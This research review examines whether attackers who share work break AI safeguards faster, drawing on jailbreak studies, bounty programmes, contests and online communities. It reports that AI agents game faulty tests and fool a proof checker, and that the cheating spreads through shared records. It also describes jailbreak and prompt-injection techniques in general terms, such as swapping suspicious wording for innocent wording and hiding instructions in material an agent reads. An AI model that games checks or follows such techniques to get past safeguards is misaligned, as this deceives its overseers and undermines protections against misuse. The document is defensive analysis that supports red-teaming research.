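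Many novices succeeded, although some failed at every attempt, and the self-described experts generally got more detailed answers and succeeded in more ways. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. The target was weak by current standards and the request was mild, so the novices' success is weak evidence of how a layered safeguard against biological misuse would perform.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, which never worked. Most of the experts imitated jailbreaks they already knew, including particular keywords. The novices' prompts were more varied and included a type of pretext that the researchers had not seen in 448 jailbreaks collected online. Yu and colleagues think knowledge of existing jailbreaks may have narrowed the experts' ideas. If so, a community's shared knowledge makes its members more successful but less inventive, much as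 it did in the programming contests.

The same paper offers some evidence that jailbreaks have separable parts. The researchers took the most effective prompt in their collection and removed or weakened one component at a time. Removing either of two components cut its success rate by almost half, and removing others had smaller effects. An attacker who had only some of the parts would therefore have seen some success. This result doesn't establish whether newer safeguards also reveal partial progress.

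Yu and colleagues also built a program that rewrote failed prompts using techniques they had extracted from earlier successes. They ran it on 766 failed attempts from the user study, and it turned 729 of them into working jailbreaks within 100 rounds each. They did not run a version without the extracted techniques, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the accumulated knowledge and how much from trying up to 100 times.

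### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Attackers can also be AI agents, which can read a shared record far faster than people can. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether they learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming task with one incorrect test, which correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy that test, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task.

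Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When they could read a record of their teammates' work, 94 percent cheated if the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent if it contained only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

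These experiments are strong evidence about how agents adopt a technique, but much weaker evidence about how they discover one. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The cheat was also easy to invent. When lone agents read a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen an example. The agents seem to have mainly got permission to cheat from their teammates. A working cheat shown to lone agents without that context raised cheating only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Later agents also didn't need to improve on earlier cheats, whereas they would have to with a jailbreak that takes several steps.

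Vaid's work also bears on memory, which matters for automated attackers that store what has worked. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39 percent cheated, so most of the increase was lost in the handover. But a written jailbreak might survive such a handover better than a disposition to break rules, since the next agent only has to reuse the text.

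The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a swarm of agents worked on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered on its own how to fool the proof checker and saved the method in its memory for future runs. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents came across the fraudulent ones. Soon the swarm had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The experiment clearly shows many agents reusing a single discovery, but it doesn't show that they needed one another to make it.

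Anthropic has come closest to comparing searchers who work alone with searchers who pool their work. For *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), it had AI agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. According to ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*, some agents worked independently on assigned sections of code, while others shared a forum and reviewed one another's work. The independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that the two arrangements found similar numbers of vulnerabilities for the same number of tokens.

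This is the best evidence against a large benefit from pooling, and it fits the mathematics. Anderson observes that when a flaw lies in one piece of code, an agent reading that piece can find it alone, as with a one-step jailbreak. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where agents may have to chain several flaws together. He cites OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, using exploits that other agents had left on a hidden message board. He thinks they might have failed without the board, but there was no comparison group.

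### A trial of isolated and pooled red-teamers

None of these experiments compared human red-teamers working alone with human red-teamers sharing their work, with both attacking the same safeguard for the same number of hours. Yu and colleagues tested only people working alone, and Anthropic compared software agents hunting for bugs.

A direct trial could recruit 480 testers, measure their skill with a short exercise, and randomly assign them to 80 groups of six with a similar mix of ability. Members of 40 groups would work alone, while members of the other 40 would share a searchable log of every attempt, including failures and partial successes. All testers would work for 20 hours over four weeks and start with the same list of known jailbreaks. They would see only what an ordinary user sees, because grey-box access could exaggerate the benefit of sharing. The developer would leave the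 safeguard unchanged throughout, and could have it block a harmless topic so that a successful jailbreak released nothing dangerous.

The main outcome would be whether anyone in a group finds a universal jailbreak, defined in advance as one method that gets useful answers to at least eight of ten test questions. A group of isolated testers would count as successful if any member succeeded. Groups in both arms would then have six people and 120 tester-hours, so neither arm would have the advantage of larger groups, which confounded the fishing-net results. The experimenters should also record how many hours each group took.

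With 40 groups in each arm, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20 to 50 percent. With 12 groups per arm, as in Derex and Boyd's experiment, it would reliably detect only a much larger rise, such as from 20 to 80 percent.

Two further arms would make the trial more useful to developers. In one, 40 groups would work in pairs for the first ten hours and share everything afterwards, to test whether sharing everything from the start makes red-teamers settle on an approach too early. In the other, 40 individuals would each work alone for 120 hours, to test whether fewer people working for longer can match the pooled groups.

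There would be less reason to worry about pooling if a sufficiently precise experiment found that pooled groups succeeded no more often, and no sooner, than isolated ones. If 8 of 40 groups succeeded in each arm, the 95 percent confidence interval would still include a difference of about 18 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to 10 points would take about 120 groups per arm. Even a precise null result would not address the danger from reuse.

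## Public jailbreak contests and bug bounties

Without such a trial, the closest available measure of what a crowd of attackers can do comes from public contests, in which organisers invite hundreds or thousands of people to attack a model, log their attempts and pay for successes. Early contests such as HackAPrompt and the online game Tensor Trust, both from 2023, collected attacks on lightly protected models. More recent ones have targeted safeguards that developers intended to use. Because contestants compete for prizes, contests are better evidence about the effect of having many attackers than about the effect of attackers sharing techniques.

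### Two tests of one defence

In early 2025 Anthropic published the results of two tests in which it offered outsiders money to break its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

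Anthropic ran the first test as a bounty through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outside researchers to report security flaws. It chose 405 of 800 applicants for their experience, available time and ethical judgment, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the method got answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. For most of the programme, participants could find out which of their answers had passed and then try once more.

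Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer.

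For the second test, in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack the classifiers for a week. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to get through eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Four entrants passed all eight, on the sixth and seventh days. One of them, a team of two, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's method was borderline, because the entrant fed the model parts of one answer.

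| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Hours per participant | 26 | 11 |
| Duration | two months | one week |
| Questions | ten, on four kinds of weapon | eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback on answers | after submission, with one retry | from an automatic grader |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, and one borderline case |

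### Why the demonstration produced a break

Luck may partly explain why the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak and the bounty did not. By the rule of three, the bounty's 4,720 hours without a find are consistent with a rate as high as one find per 1,600 hours, and the demonstration produced one in 3,700 hours. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, a single universal jailbreak would have turned up in the demonstration rather than the bounty 44 percent of the time. All four complete passes would have turned up in the demonstration only about 4 percent of the time, which suggests that the demonstration was easier. This comparison is rough because Anthropic graded the two tests differently.

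The demonstration probably tested a different system from the one in the bounty. The bounty's prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Anthropic then trained a version for chemical weapons that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and presumably used it for the demonstration. A classifier that lets far more harmless text through is likely to let more attacks through too. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty's prompts, classifiers built by the newer method blocked more of them than the prototype had, but the participants had not written those prompts to defeat the newer classifiers.

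Contest entrants also got much more feedback than the bounty's participants. Anthropic points out that entrants learned from its automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions in a laboratory to find out.

Prize money explains less of the difference, because the top prizes were similar, at $15,000 and $20,000, and Anthropic did not announce the demonstration's prizes until two days after it opened. But the bounty paid for partial success, so its participants had less reason to continue once they had some acceptable answers.

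The level of participation can't be the main reason either, since the demonstration had more people but fewer hours. There is little sign that entrants shared techniques widely, and prizes for the first person to succeed gave them a reason not to. But the winning pair worked together, and everyone could read the newly published paper, which described in general terms what had worked in the bounty. One of those strategies, replacing suspicious wording with innocent wording, was also among the most successful in the demonstration. Entrants may have copied it from the paper or thought of it themselves.

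The timing suggests that entrants learned as they went. If effort and the success rate had stayed constant, there would have been a less than 1 percent chance of all four complete passes falling in the last two of the seven days. But working through eight levels also takes time, and news of the first complete pass may have helped. The Decoder quotes an Anthropic researcher who announced that pass on 9 February, a day before the demonstration closed. The announcement revealed no technique, but it showed other entrants that success was possible.

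### What the bounty's participants had found between them

The bounty's results are less reassuring if the participants are treated as one group. Sharma and colleagues combined each person's reports but not reports from different people. At the half-detail standard, four reports contained successful answers to even the hardest question, so the participants together answered all ten questions.

That is not a universal jailbreak, which requires one method. But an attacker needs the answers and has no reason to care whether one method produced them all. The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Many of the successful reports also exploited the grading, either by rewording the question until it was nearly harmless or by producing answers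 so long that they were bound to include some of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores imply.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much the classifiers would hinder someone who needs help with a long series of steps. They assume a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step and partial information otherwise, and conclude that the safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude. An attacker working alone on ten steps would have a 0.6 percent chance of getting a detailed answer to every one. If five such attackers shared their answers, and their failures were unrelated, the chance would be 90 percent. The true figure would be lower because some questions were hard for nearly everyone, but their estimate depends heavily on the attacker working alone.

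*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on a later Anthropic design, in which no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. If the later design yielded one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as the demonstration did, there would still be about a 63 percent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours.

### Contests against AI agents

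The largest contests have targeted AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held one with AISI in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, the agent acted as a medical clerk and was not allowed to reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every job.

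About 3 percent of attempts succeeded, though Zou and colleagues give an overall success rate of 12.7 percent because they divide by user sessions rather than attempts. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, worked in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for direct requests. Some successes were trivial. For example, one contestant who had to make an agent speak French against its instructions got it to repeat "week-end" a hundred times.

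A few contestants came close to the maximum score of 968, which counted each combination of model and job once per person. Gray Swan later interviewed a contestant who had scored 924, which tied for first place but ranked fourth on speed, so at least four people must have reached that score. Against these targets, a few experts working alone each succeeded on nearly as many combinations as all the contestants together.

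Successful attacks were also easy to reuse. Zou and colleagues collected 4,700 of them and tried them on 19 models. With ten tries per task, these attacks broke most of the models, including models that had not been in the contest, on nearly every task. One attack, a template with a blank for the harmful task, worked on 58 percent of the tasks against Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Gray Swan's next large contest used only prompt injection and added a requirement that the agent's final reply not reveal the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all of them.

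The 50 most active of the 464 participants made 88 percent of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. Success rates per attempt were therefore roughly the same inside and outside this group, so the concentration reflects how much people tried as well as how skilled they were. An evaluator who counts all 464 as full-time attackers would greatly overestimate the size of the crowd.

Dziemian and colleagues also searched for attacks that worked in several scenarios with only slight changes. The most versatile worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. All the successful versions of it came from one person, and three other templates also had only one user each. Hundreds of people might have used these templates in a community that shared its attacks. The contest therefore shows how widely one attack can work, but it doesn't capture most of the harm that would follow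 if the person who found it posted it.

An attack's usefulness against other models depends on which model it first broke. Contestants found few attacks that broke Opus, but the 44 that Dziemian and colleagues retested worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on every other model. None of the retested attacks that had first broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A group that pooled only its successful attacks on the best-protected model would therefore have a collection useful against all the others. Prizes for the number of breaks encourage contestants to spend their time on weak models, which would add little to that collection.

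Throughout the contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of successful attacks. The success rate for several models rose at certain points, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that contestants had just found an effective strategy and were reusing it. The results reflect the models' own training, because the researchers asked developers to switch off any separate classifiers.

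Gray Swan has kept running the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty in which contestants attack agents inside the software customers use. That target is closer to a complete safeguard than a bare model.

### Defences that looked strong in static tests

Testing a defence only by replaying old attacks doesn't show how well it holds up once attackers adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

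Static attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2 percent with static attacks to 96 percent with the search. PIGuard, a separate classifier that screens text for injections, was the most resistant filter, but the search still beat it 71 percent of the time.

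In the search, one language model proposed attacks and another scored them from 1 to 10, so that the first could improve on the failed attacks that scored highest. Nasr and colleagues explain that if the scores had shown only success or failure, the search would have been random guessing. A language model could recognise partial progress against many of these defences. In a separate experiment on a defence called Data Sentinel, an attacking model made almost no progress at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a full bypass.

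Published information also helped. The search's success rate against MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden second check, rose from 76 percent to 95 percent when the attacking model was given details of how the defence worked.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could compare people directly with the automated search in 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them using up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

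The gap between 75 and 100 percent is some of the best evidence that a crowd can do more than its strongest member. The contestants did not need to share techniques to produce it, because different people succeeded where the best contestant had failed. The comparison favours the crowd, which had many more attempts, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would also have improved the search. An evaluator who hired only the best contestant would still have judged safe a quarter of the scenarios that somebody could break.

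The contest's success rates for individual defences are much less informative. With Spotlighting, 43.7 percent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 28.8 percent without it. The defence is unlikely to have made the model so much weaker. Contestants chose which challenges to enter and how often to submit, so the two groups of submissions may have come from people with different levels of skill or practice.

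### What software bounties suggest about newcomers

Companies paid for reports of software flaws long before they paid for jailbreaks. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied rewards from 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. The number of bugs found in a programme grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers would find about 2.14 times as many bugs.

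Each researcher, however, soon reached a limit. Within one programme, a researcher's tenth find was about one seventieth as common as a first. Across all programmes it was about one eleventh as common, so people who moved to new targets kept finding bugs for longer. Maillart and colleagues reason that each person's skills and habits of thought reveal certain flaws and then little more. They advise programmes to spend money on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping researchers who have already done well.

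Finds in a typical programme fell to about 40 percent of the first week's level by the tenth week. The data can't fully separate running out of ideas from losing interest, because researchers also left when other programmes offered easier bugs or better pay. The exponent of 1.10 doesn't show that researchers help one another either, since programmes with more bugs to find may attract more people, and the data include only researchers who earned a reward.

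Successes in Gray Swan's contests kept rising in step with attempts, which seems to contradict this, but the difference probably comes from the scoring. A software company normally pays once for each bug and then fixes it, so the next researcher must find something new. In the agent contests, a person could use one weakness against many models and scenarios, and the organisers counted every success. A red team that counts successful prompts could therefore mistake repeated use of one trick for a steady supply of new flaws.

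Maillart and colleagues' advice conflicts with the earlier calculation for a four-step jailbreak, in which fewer people working for longer found much more. The right choice depends on what limits the testers. More hours help a tester who has completed two steps and needs time for the rest, but do little for one who has run out of ideas. The bounty on Constitutional Classifiers averaged more than twice as many hours per participant as the demonstration and found less, but the system changed between them, so the comparison is a poor test of the two approaches.

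Organisers have taken some interest in newcomers. Gray Swan paid $100 each to the first 50 new users who broke a model in the 2025 contest, and its *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026 to find "the Next Generation of AI Red Teamers".

### What contest rules hide

Contests are designed in ways that discourage contestants from sharing techniques. Gray Swan's rules for its 2025 event, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, required contestants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after it ended. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, and a rival could take the prize by finding a shorter one. This gives contestants good reason to refine their own attacks but no reason to help each other. Contest results therefore reflect many people working mostly alone, and are likely to understate what the same people could do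 if they shared partial findings.

The 2025 rules also banned automation, and contestants had to write every submission by hand. Real attackers can run programs like the one Nasr and colleagues used and give them everything that has already worked.

Other rules make the attacker's job easier than in practice. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration so that entrants could search for weaknesses in one fixed target. Entrants sent more than 300,000 messages, an average of nearly 900 each. In normal use, Anthropic could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers once it understood an attack. The winning entries arrived on the sixth and seventh days, so a repair or a ban on the fifth might have stopped them. But Anthropic would have had to catch attacks that had not yet fully worked, and banned users can sometimes open new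 accounts. A permanent bounty on a system that the developer keeps repairing is closer to real conditions than a week-long contest.

The people developers worry about most may never enter a contest or bounty program. Anthropic screened its bounty applicants for ethical judgment, which is sensible but excludes the attackers the safeguard is meant to stop. An attacker who planned to use a working jailbreak would lose it by reporting it, and Maillart and colleagues warn that even ordinary researchers may be tempted to sell their discoveries on the black market. Contests also attract people who are good at manipulating models, few of whom are likely to know much about making weapons. This hardly mattered in Anthropic's demonstration, because an automatic grader assessed the chemistry for the participants. Outside a contest, an attacker would need that expertise or would need to know someone who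 had it.

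## How jailbreaks spread in online communities

People have shared jailbreaks freely on Reddit and Discord since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and strangers have copied and rewritten them, whereas contest prizes give people a reason to keep a good attack to themselves. These communities are the closest thing to a collective adversary that researchers can observe. The most detailed record covers 2023 and models that developers have long since replaced, so it is better evidence about how people copy jailbreaks than about how well current safeguards work.

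### The JailbreakHub collection

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks or posted them in places meant for jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues call their system for collecting and testing these prompts JailbreakHub.

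To trace copying, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. They linked pairs that were more than half alike, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 families. They call these families "communities", meaning groups of texts rather than people. They dated each family by its first and last appearance in the collection. Because the method compares wording, a jailbreak that expressed an existing idea in new words would probably land in a different family.

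About nine in ten jailbreak families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones appeared in seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and adapted the jailbreaks that worked, and that the others soon disappeared. That is plausible, but a family with more prompts would seem to last longer anyway. Two posts placed at random within a year would be four months apart on average, while twenty would span eleven months.

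If communities select jailbreaks that work, the widely copied ones should succeed more often, and they did, but only slightly. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the eleven largest families got answers to forbidden questions 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent for a random sample of 129 others. Sixteen of those 129 worked more than 95 percent of the time. Most jailbreaks worked fairly well on such a weak model, so users had little reason to prefer one over another.

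Some sites had users rate jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a paper about detecting jailbreaks as they change, describes how JailbreakChat users voted prompts up if they worked and down if they failed. The site listed prompts by net votes, so visitors could start with the most popular ones. But a ranking also leads everyone to the same few prompts, and the developer can read it too.

### From Discord to the open web

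The earliest and most widespread family of jailbreak prompts grew from one called DAN, short for "do anything now", which told ChatGPT to play a character who ignored its rules. Shen and colleagues first saw it on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and a month later its variants were on other Reddit forums and Discord. Another large family appeared that February and combined several kinds of deception. Its prompts were on average more than twice as long as those in the DAN family.

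This looks like the accumulation that the laboratory experiments set out to study, with people adding new parts to a design that already worked. The additions may not have helped. Jailbreaks grew longer over the year, but length had no statistically significant relationship with success among the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested.

Jailbreaks usually reached the websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. From September 2023, however, websites supplied more than three-quarters of the new jailbreaks, and two of the large families appeared on only one site.

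Some delays were much longer, and apparently deliberate. One family that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments on Discord in which users asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A developer who watched only the websites would have learned of this family more than three months after it appeared on Discord.

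The measured delays probably understate how long groups can keep a jailbreak private. They come only from jailbreak families that eventually leaked, and Shen and colleagues found all six Discord servers through a public directory, so a group that kept its jailbreaks secret would be missing from the data.

### The November 2023 update

OpenAI released new versions of GPT-3.5 during the year, which let Shen and colleagues test the same jailbreaks on three of them. The table gives the share of forbidden questions that each version answered.

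| | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 0.410 | 0.413 | 0.416 |
| Eleven largest families, average | 0.685 | 0.671 | 0.103 |
| Eleven largest families, best prompt | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.477 |
| Other jailbreaks, average | 0.644 | 0.614 | 0.162 |
| Other jailbreaks, best prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.867 |

The values in the first row are high because the questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, which the model often answered without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks made more difference to questions about illegal activity, where they raised the success rate on the March version from 5 to 52 percent on average. The best prompt worked every time.

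The June version barely affected the jailbreaks, but on the November version 71 percent of the prompts from the largest families worked less than a tenth of the time. A plain question got an answer four times as often as one with a well-known jailbreak. The model even refused to add one and one when the request included an old jailbreak. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks, and the safeguard seems to have reacted to the jailbreak's text regardless of the question.

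A safeguard of this kind is vulnerable to small changes in wording. When Shen and colleagues altered 10 percent of the words in the prompts, the success rate of the most effective prompt rose from 0.477 to 0.857. The average rose from 0.103 to 0.279, so the typical jailbreak still failed most of the time. Fewer than ten altered versions were usually enough to beat a prompt's original success rate.

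The researchers made these changes themselves, and their collection ended a few weeks after the update. Their result shows that attackers could have repaired the best jailbreaks with little effort, but not how soon anyone did.

Three jailbreaks outside the largest families still worked more than 80 percent of the time without any changes. Two came from Discord and one from the website FlowGPT. They may have survived because few people used them, which would have given OpenAI less chance to notice them. A red team that replayed only the most popular jailbreaks would have missed all three.

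### Copying in a game that recorded failures

JailbreakHub contains only what people chose to post. It has no record of failed attempts or of what readers did with the prompts they saw. The online game Tensor Trust fills some of these gaps. Each player wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account, then tried to trick other players' models into granting access. Players could read the text and outcome of every attack on their own account.

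Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 logged attempts from June 2023 to February 2024, including players' tests of their own defences. When an attack broke a player's defence, the player reused the text against somebody else within a week in 10 percent of cases. The figure was 0.03 percent for similar attacks circulating at the time that had not reached the player. Most of the copying happened within a day.

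Players succeeded more often when they copied attacks. Texts that a player had received before using them worked 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for texts that the player was the first to use. Received texts made up 9 percent of attacks and 23 percent of successes. New texts still produced nearly half of all successes because players tried so many of them.

Pooling differs from reuse in that people pass on unfinished work, and the game also offers rare evidence on whether they do. In a near-miss, the model began its response by granting access but added more text, so the game counted the attack as a failure. Players reused the exact text of near-misses in only 1.0 percent of cases, little more than the 0.7 percent for other failures.

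Players were more willing to use close variants. Near-misses and successes raised the chance that a player would later use a related text by about the same amount, which might mean that players were finishing one another's work. But in 58 percent of near-misses, the same attacker broke in within the next hour, nearly always with a different text, so some players may have copied the successful attack instead.

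Players who were already attacking often did most of the copying. Those who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week were 17 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one. Among players who had made none, the difference was 0.4 points. In this game, copying made frequent attackers more effective but brought in hardly any new ones. However, newcomers rarely had anything to copy, since only 77 of the 3,244 attackers had received an attack before making their first. Visitors to a jailbreak forum, by contrast, have usually gone there looking for a prompt.

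Defenders learned from the same record. After players changed a defence that had failed, the success rate of similar attacks against them fell by about 25 percentage points relative to other players. The defences were short instructions to models such as GPT-3.5, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well modern safeguards work.

### The crowd and its regulars

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks in the JailbreakHub data, 632 (79 percent) did so only once. Another 28 kept contributing for more than 100 days and posted about nine jailbreaks each. The most active account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly moved on to newer models such as GPT-4.

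By these figures, the 28 regulars posted about 18 percent of the collection, while people who posted once supplied 45 percent. Attempts in Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest were far more concentrated among the busiest participants. The contest counted every failed attempt, while the collection includes only the jailbreaks that people posted at the end of their search, so the regulars on Discord may have done much more of the searching than their share of posts suggests.

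Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing. A single post from an account is weak evidence that its owner is an amateur, since an expert may post only once or use several accounts. Comparing the success rates of jailbreaks from regular and occasional contributors would test more directly which group is more skilled. Shen and colleagues did not report this comparison, though their data should allow it.

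For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, and concluded that the activity was a team effort. In the interviews, held in December 2022 and January 2023, people described group chats where they adopted one another's ideas or sent back variations. One professional red-teamer recalled starting with a method from academic research, then starting over with what people on Twitter were doing.

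The active community may have been tiny. One interviewee thought it was "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". But Inie and colleagues recruited interviewees by approaching the most active people and asking them for more names, which is likely to find a small circle who know one another. This method cannot show how much that circle relied on people outside it.

Most interviewees kept no structured record of their prompts or the model's answers, and much of the shared knowledge consisted of screenshots scattered across the internet. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. People working this way probably often repeat what others have tried.

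Far more people try jailbreaking than contribute techniques. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed British adults in mid-2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. About a third used a chatbot at least weekly, and a quarter of those had tried to get an answer it had refused to give. That is roughly one adult in eleven, but most of them were curious, having fun or looking for information. Forum membership is also a poor guide to the number of serious attackers. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, and they collected jailbreaks from 183 of them.

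The evidence is consistent with a few regulars doing most of the work of refining jailbreaks and spreading them between online spaces, while many more people occasionally post something useful. A developer could hire many of the regulars, but the occasional contributors are harder to replace because nobody knows in advance which of them will find something that works.

### Measurements since 2025

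Public jailbreaks appear to have become much less effective. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 distinct prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025, altered them in 71 ways, and tested the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2 percent of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.6 percent on GPT-4.5 to 4.1 percent on Claude 4 Sonnet.

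The drop from the 2023 rates is too large to dismiss, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Many of the 71 alterations may have ruined prompts that worked as posted. An attacker could also try every version of a prompt and needs only one to work, so the share of prompts that can succeed may be well above 2 percent.

Prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for Reddit and 1.3 percent for GitHub. Gasmi and colleagues credit Discord's live chat, which lets people refine attacks together. However, they did not measure collaboration, and Discord users also relied more on emotional and social manipulation, which generally worked better than technical disguises.

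Gasmi and colleagues may also have left near-duplicate prompts in their tests. They report 199,368 tests and attribute the excess over their planned total to retries. But 312 prompts would produce exactly that number, and they had 312 before removing near-duplicates. If the duplicates stayed in, the most heavily copied prompts had extra weight in the results.

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) dispute the idea of an arms race. In more than two million conversations, they found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chat, by measures such as vocabulary and how far the text could be compressed. Where the data allowed comparison over time, users' messages grew no more complex, while the models' answers became less toxic after June 2023. They conclude that the limits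 of human ingenuity put a practical ceiling on how complex jailbreaks become.

Their definition of a jailbreak undermines this conclusion. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's messages and the model's answers as toxic, so a polite exchange about growing a pathogen would count as normal. By a similar measure, only 0.01 percent of the answers Shen and colleagues obtained with the original DAN family were toxic, which suggests how much this definition could miss. Complex language is also a doubtful sign of skill, since refining a jailbreak may make it simpler. The fall in toxic answers is better evidence that model updates helped against ordinary users.

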